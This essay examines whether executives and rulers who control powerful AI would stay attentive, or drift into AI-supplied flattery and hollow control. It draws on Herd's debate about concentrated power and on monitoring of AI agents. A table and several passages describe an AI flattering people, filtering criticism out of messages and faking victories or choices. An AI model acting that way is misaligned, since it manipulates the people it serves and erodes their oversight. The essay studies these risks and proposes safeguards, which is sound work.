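Chief executives may find that test harder than programmers do. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, argues that they are unusually prone to overestimate AI because they are "sufficiently distant from the last mile of work". In his example, someone is delighted with a contract AI has generated before anyone has checked the terms or connected it to past contracts. Angelo (2026), in *Sweeping Silicon Valley layoffs are proof that tech CEOs are suffering from*, links this to executives who replace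 staff with AI before they know whether it can do the work. Levie still advises chief executives to use AI much more, so that they learn what it can't do.

Ronacher discovered his mistake when he tried to use his own tools. An executive who hands a project to her staff may never discover hers, because they finish the work for her or are reluctant to tell her the project was useless.

Brin seems to check what AI gives him. He told the Stanford audience that he turned to AI "all the time" and typically asked for five ideas, expecting to throw away about three. He also said he liked to talk to Gemini while driving, for example to ask how much power a new data centre would need and what it would cost.

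## Whether these drives would protect the people who control powerful AI

Founders and politicians who fight to stay in charge usually want something to happen in the world, such as a cure for a disease, a new law or a competitor's defeat. Defenders of the reassuring view can fairly say that such a person would treat the mere feeling of success as a distraction. The British founders who left their companies when they lost real power fit this view. About half the students in De Brigard's study would have stayed in a simulation, but nobody selects students for their determination to run things. People with that determination may care more about what is real, though nobody has measured this.

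Competition also makes inattention risky for the chief executive of an AI company, because the market can change greatly in fifteen months. Ramp, which issues corporate cards, tracks which AI services its American customers pay for. At the start of 2025 about 10 per cent of them paid for Anthropic's Claude. In April 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI, by 34.4 per cent to 32.3, and it later led by 44.8 to 40.6, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, an article on a German stock-market site. Ramp's customers include many technology firms, so the figures don't describe American business as a whole.

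Controllers can also use AI, which no earlier ruler had, to guard against their own inattention. A chief executive could ask it to track how long she spends on each document and to alert her board if she starts approving things she hasn't opened. She would be setting the limit while still attentive, like the gamer who never bought *World of Warcraft*.

The people now in charge have already resisted many temptations. The very rich have long been able to buy any drug, gamble any sum and pay people to admire them. Those still in charge have also kept working since online games and social media arrived.

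If one of these defences fails, another may still work. A controller who doesn't much care whether his success is real may still fear losing to a rival, and one without a close rival may still have asked for a warning.

### Why a strong drive may not be enough

People with strong desires are also easier to tempt than people who want little, because a designer can see what to offer them. A founder who has spent twenty years trying to beat competitors has left a long public record of what excites him. If developers train an assistant to keep its users satisfied, and he responds best to feeling in command, it will give him more decisions to make. This is an example of the accidental search for human weaknesses that Wei Dai describes, and the founder's weakness is unusually obvious.

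An AI can also easily imitate what such a person wants. Praise takes almost no effort to produce. Providing a victory may only require choosing the right comparison, since almost any company is ahead of its competitors on some measure. To feel in command, people used to need human subordinates, who argue, ask for promotion and leave. AI agents do none of this, and Anthropic had about 30,000 of them working at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026.

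Wanting real outcomes only partly protects a controller, because AI agents do real research and engineering. She can spend all day directing agents that write useful software, without ever retreating into a simulation, and still neglect the decisions only she can make. For example, she might approve the release of a new model on a recommendation she hasn't read.

Someone looking only at her hours would miss the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at the company because Claude produces so much code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer's AI produces ten times as much as before and she works 20 per cent longer in response. If she reads as carefully as she used to, she now covers 12 per cent of the output instead of all of it, so she has much less control over it despite working more.

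Monitoring software can help, but it also determines what people see. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that one of Anthropic's systems flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases reach a human. A person who studied all 50 closely would still depend on the software to have picked the right one out of every 2,000. This may be sensible, since nobody could read 100,000 transcripts, but it means that the people in charge can no longer keep control through diligence alone.

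The other defences have gaps too. Rivals punish only bad results, so a controller whose AI makes good decisions can stop paying attention for a long time without losing anything. An AI's warnings work only if he heeds them. If the assistant tells him that he has approved 40 documents unread, he may reply, perhaps correctly, that all 40 were fine. The pleasures he has resisted were mostly alternatives to work, but the new ones may come as part of it.

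There is therefore a good case that these drives would protect the people who control powerful AI from anything like Nozick's tank, but the case is much weaker for a job that slowly turns into an imitation of the real one.

### What would satisfy each drive, and what would only seem to

An imitation would be harder to detect for some drives than for others. The table lists what each drive needs from the outside world and what would reveal that it was missing.

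| Drive | What real satisfaction needs | What a substitute would look like | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | A result that works, and that the person helped to produce | The AI solves the problem and leaves an easy last step, or sets hard puzzles whose answers nobody uses | Strangers try to use the result; the person tries a similar task alone |
| Status | Respect from people who are free to withhold it | Praise from an AI, or real messages from which an AI has removed the criticism | A secret ballot, an anonymous staff survey, a blunt friend |
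| Power | Events that would have gone differently without the person's decision | A choice between options that lead to the same outcome, or approval of something already under way | The person reverses a decision and checks what changes |
| Rivalry | An independent opponent who could win | An opponent tuned to lose narrowly, or a scoreboard that shows only the contests the person is winning | Sales, votes or test results that someone else collects |
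| Moral mission | People who are actually better off | Moving stories from a few of those people, or an argument that the duty is done | Independent surveys of those the mission is meant to help; critics with access to the facts |

In every row, the exposure comes from something outside the control of the AI that supplies the satisfaction. A founder who asks her assistant whether customers like the product is relying on the assistant to check its own work. She will learn more by phoning ten customers she picked herself.

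Success against rivals is probably the hardest to fake at present, because competitors publish their own results and gladly announce their wins. Status is much easier to fake. Someone who controls powerful AI already learns most of what the public thinks of him from summaries prepared by other people, and he would hardly notice if an AI prepared more flattering ones.

Power is an unusual case because a person rarely tests whether his decisions matter. Reversing one as a test is disruptive, and a good adviser will often have recommended what he would have chosen anyway. If he approves 98 out of 100 recommendations from an AI, he can't tell from that number whether he fully agrees with an excellent adviser or has stopped deciding.

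People with a moral mission have the best reason to reject a pleasant illusion, but little reason to reject Nozick's result machine, which would produce the results they want in the real world. If an AI is feeding the hungry better than a founder could, there is a danger that she will stop checking whether they are being fed.

### When the work becomes optional

Profits fell at American firms after their owners died, which suggests that many of those owners were needed. Being needed is a reason to work, and AI may remove that reason.

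In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude was doing. It used a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology. At level 0 AI plays no part in a task, and at level 3 it can do large portions under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5 it works without human involvement. According to Mint, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and had not reached level 5 in any of the work measured.

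Anthropic rated its own work, using internal records such as Slack messages, so outsiders can't easily check the figure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, studied the company independently that autumn. According to Globaia, METR estimated that the pace of progress there had about doubled, and warned that the public has to take more on trust than would be ideal. The doubling supports the claim that AI is speeding up the research, but it doesn't confirm the 26 per cent, which is a share of tasks rather than a measure of pace.

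Leading a research task is also different from deciding what the company should build and when to release it. None of these figures measures how much of a chief executive's job an AI could do. Still, AI has taken over some skilled tasks very quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached almost the maximum score fifteen months later. Some of today's controllers could well still be in office when their work becomes optional.

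The invented founder described earlier gets 1 point a year from her pay and 30 from her job, and she turned down a beach worth 25. If 12 of those 30 points came from knowing that the company needed her, and an AI could run it as well as she can, working would be worth only 19 points and she would choose the beach. Ordinary comfort would be enough to make her stop working, even without a superstimulus.

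She also has no reason to resign. Going to the beach is worth 25 points if she resigns and 30 if she keeps the post, because she still gets 4 points from her title and 1 from her pay.

People do carry on with activities that machines do better. Chess players still train for hours although a phone can beat the world champion. But chess tournaments ban help from computers, and companies compete under no such rule. A founder who insisted on making decisions that an AI would make better would put her company at a disadvantage. Rivalry would then push her to hand over more of the work instead of keeping her attention on it, until the competition was mostly between AIs acting for people who had stopped following it.

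### When the rivalry ends

Rivalry could also disappear. Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, argued in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that the first AIs with human-level general ability will probably take orders from the project's leaders, and that those leaders like power. He expects the first group with such an AI to act before others catch up, because anyone with a similar system could attack first. If that group succeeded, nobody would be left to punish its mistakes.

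Most people find this prospect frightening. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Herd argues that it might turn out well. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Most people, including most powerful people, feel more goodwill than ill will towards others.
2. How they behave, and in time what they become, depends heavily on whether they feel threatened.
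3. No ruler in history has been secure. Many risked torture and death if they lost power, and had to exploit their subjects to keep it.
4. A person with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be safe, and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost to himself.
5. An honest and extremely able adviser would also free him from the ignorance behind many historical disasters.
6. Over decades or centuries, he would therefore probably become a better person.

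Herd says that "secure power probably purifies". He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance that the person who takes control is truly horrible at 1 to 10 per cent. He repeatedly stresses how unsure he is. He would prefer a slowdown or a pause, and defends concentrated power mainly because he thinks it is less dangerous than giving everyone an AI that can invent weapons.

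Herd mostly asks whether a secure ruler would be kind, but part of his optimism also depends on whether the ruler would pay attention. He expects the ruler to be happy because the ruler can simply ask his AI how to become happy and fulfilled. Past rulers got bored and cranky, Herd notes, but they didn't have unlimited power over their own experiences and minds. This is reassuring if unhappy rulers are the main danger. But asking an AI how to be fulfilled is the kind of request that worried Wei Dai, because the most satisfying answer may take over the ruler's life.

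Herd doubts that a ruler would block moral or cultural progress forever, because the ruler might relent "if only out of boredom or curiosity". If engineered satisfaction worked, it would remove the boredom and might satisfy the curiosity too, leaving the ruler with no particular reason to reconsider.

Herd had developed the argument in a month-long written debate with the blogger cousin_it, published as *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026). One commenter on the debate made the objection closest to this worry. The commenter argued that people usually improve themselves because something is wrong with their lives, and that they turn to the hard work only after entertainment stops distracting them. A superintelligence could provide distractions that never stop working. The commenter doubted that a three-year-old who got whatever they asked for, and met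 no difficulty unless they requested it, would grow into a good adult.

The same commenter put the point in terms of chance. Suppose that every day the ruler has some small chance, e, of asking for the kind of reflection Herd hopes for. Given enough time, he seems bound to ask. But suppose he also has a small daily chance, d, of first asking for some change to himself that ends any interest in reflecting. If both chances stay constant, the chance that reflection comes first is

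e / (e + d)

If d is twice as large as e, that chance is one in three, however many centuries he has. Herd's long time horizon helps only if rulers seldom make requests they can't reverse.

Herd replied that the ruler's values don't need to change, because a ruler with slightly more goodwill than malice only has to tell the AI to make people's lives better. If the ruler gave that instruction and the AI understood it well, his later absorption might do little harm. But if he became absorbed first, the AI would keep following the instructions he gave it during the struggle for power, which would probably be worse.

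Another commenter pointed out that many people are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. Herd agreed that a ruler would feel this too, and thought it might lead him to treat people well, since that is the simplest way to be admired. He conceded that the ruler could instead have the AI make everyone think highly of him, but said this would hardly satisfy a wish for real approval. So the desire for status might keep a ruler interested in his subjects even after he stopped fearing rivals, provided he wants their honest opinion.

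Cousin_it and Herd disagree about whether the ruler would hear an honest opinion. Cousin_it argued that rulers have always wanted yes-men and "now they want a yes-man AI", which would let them drift into a world of their own where other people seem less important or less real. Herd thinks a superintelligence would be too capable to flatter anyone by accident, so the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember having asked. But Herd also admits that leaders tend to avoid people who raise uncomfortable questions, and that this tendency will lead them to ask their AI for flattery.

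A commenter on the longer essay called its evidence "wishful thinking", arguing that most people understand evil as cruelty for small gains. Herd answered that the ruler he had in mind would have nothing to gain. Neither can cite an example, since nobody has held this kind of power.

Cousin_it thinks that several AI-equipped rulers would keep competing, and that those who spent least on ordinary people would win. This competition would keep the rulers alert but harm everyone else, which anyone relying on rivalry to prevent absorption should probably take into account.

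### What a small yearly chance adds up to

Even if the drives protect most controllers in most years, a small risk accumulates. Suppose, purely as an invented example, that a controller has a 3 per cent chance of becoming absorbed in any given year. The chance of getting through ten years is 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times, or 74 per cent, so the chance of absorption at some point is 26 per cent. (The match with Claude's 26 per cent is a coincidence.)

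With n controllers whose risks are independent, each with a yearly chance p, the chance that at least one becomes absorbed within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If the drive has an independent 3 per cent chance of failing for each controller each year, it protects any one of them for ten years about three times in four. With ten controllers, the chance of at least one failure over the same period is 1 − 0.97^100, or 95 per cent.

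Whether one failure matters depends on what a single controller can do. If each of the ten runs a system that could cause a disaster by itself, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, the relevant figure is the 95 per cent chance that at least one of them stops paying attention. A disaster would not necessarily follow, since staff or luck may prevent it.

If the ten instead sit on one board that decides by majority, it would take six absorbed members to make a majority. If nobody recovers, the chance of that within ten years is only about 2.5 per cent. That figure somewhat understates the risk, because absorbed members still vote. If three members are absorbed and sign whatever the AI recommends, its proposals need only three more votes from the seven who still read them.

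The calculation also assumes that one controller's absorption tells us nothing about another's. That might have been reasonable when one magnate drank and another gambled. It would be a poor assumption if all ten used the same AI assistant, because an update that made it irresistible to one of them would reach the other nine that day. In the extreme case they all become absorbed together or not at all:

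| Chance within ten years | Independent risks | One shared product, all or none |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of ten absorbed | 95% | 26% |
| At least six of ten absorbed | 2.5% | 26% |

When everyone in a group uses the same product, it is less likely that any of them will be absorbed, but about ten times more likely that most of them will be. Sharing a product is therefore particularly bad for boards and committees, whose members are supposed to catch one another's lapses. The actual probabilities would lie somewhere between the two columns, since people respond differently to the same product.

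Nobody knows the true yearly chance that a controller becomes absorbed, and even a clean record could not rule out a substantial risk. Suppose researchers followed 20 controllers for ten years and none became absorbed. That would make a chance of 3 per cent a year very unlikely. But at 1.5 per cent a year, which means a 14 per cent chance over a decade, researchers would still see such a record about one time in twenty. The record would also cover only the temptations of those ten years. If the products kept improving, so that the yearly chance rose from 1 per cent in the first year to 10 per cent in the tenth, one controller's total risk would be 43 per cent.

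### Successors and officials

Some of the people in charge will be replaced during those ten years. Herd thinks control will probably fall to whoever is US president at the time. A president has won a hard contest for power and status, but may have no interest in how AI works, so may rely more on what an AI or its makers tell him. A hired manager may have spent a career pleasing boards, and an official who inherits a government project may simply have been next in line.

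These people needn't be worse controllers. Someone who wants power less gives a designer less to exploit, and may be more willing to hand over control when the job no longer interests her. But they can't be assumed to share the founders' drives, so an organisation that relies on its founder's drive to work should find another protection before she leaves.

### Safeguards that use the drives, and safeguards that don't need them

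Shared authority makes use of the power motive. If two people must both approve the release of a model, each has a reason to notice when the other stops paying attention, because that is either a risk or a chance to gain power. The arrangement fails if they trust each other completely, or if both ask the same AI what to do. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This is meant to prevent a small group from seizing power, but it would also make it harder for one product to absorb everyone's attention at once.

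Forethought also warns that leaders could acquire an AI workforce loyal only to them. That would remove another check, because human employees gossip when the boss has lost interest, and some complain to the board.

Outside advisers depend on the controller wanting real results. A founder who wants to cure a disease should welcome an adviser who will tell her that the drug doesn't work, but one who mainly wants admiration will find a reason to end the contract. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could also check whether senior people read what they are sent, though nothing suggests that this is planned. They would still depend on the company's cooperation. Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped a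 planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusions.

Tests of attention rely least on motives. Airports insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine, to check that they are paying attention. A board could test a chief executive the same way, by planting a serious mistake in an occasional recommendation and blocking it from taking effect. Suppose an attentive reader catches 80 per cent of such mistakes and an inattentive one 20 per cent. If the board plants five and sets the pass mark at three, the attentive reader passes 94 per cent of the time and the inattentive one 6 per cent. The catch rates are invented, but the example suggests that a few tests a year could be enough to tell the two apart.

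The mistakes have to come from people or a different AI, since the controller's own assistant might point them out. The test also measures only whether she reads, not whether she has good judgment. A proud executive may find it insulting, although one who is confident of passing could benefit from publishing the results.

Controllers motivated by status want praise, so they are the wrong people to set limits on flattery. The limits would be more reliable if the developer built them into the product and users couldn't switch them off. Herd's remark that a ruler would have to ask for flattery suggests a simpler version, in which the AI reports any such request to the board. Controllers driven by rivalry have the best reason to accept limits, because being flattered helps their competitors. But a rule against compliments would not cover one-sided facts, which made people more certain of their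 views in the chatbot experiments.

Unless controllers accept them voluntarily, all of these measures need someone who can impose them, such as a board, a court, a regulator or a large customer. Herd thinks a person who already holds secure power is unlikely to bind himself to any future course, because that would mean giving up freedom. If Herd is right, controllers will have to accept the safeguards while they still have rivals and other people can still insist on them.
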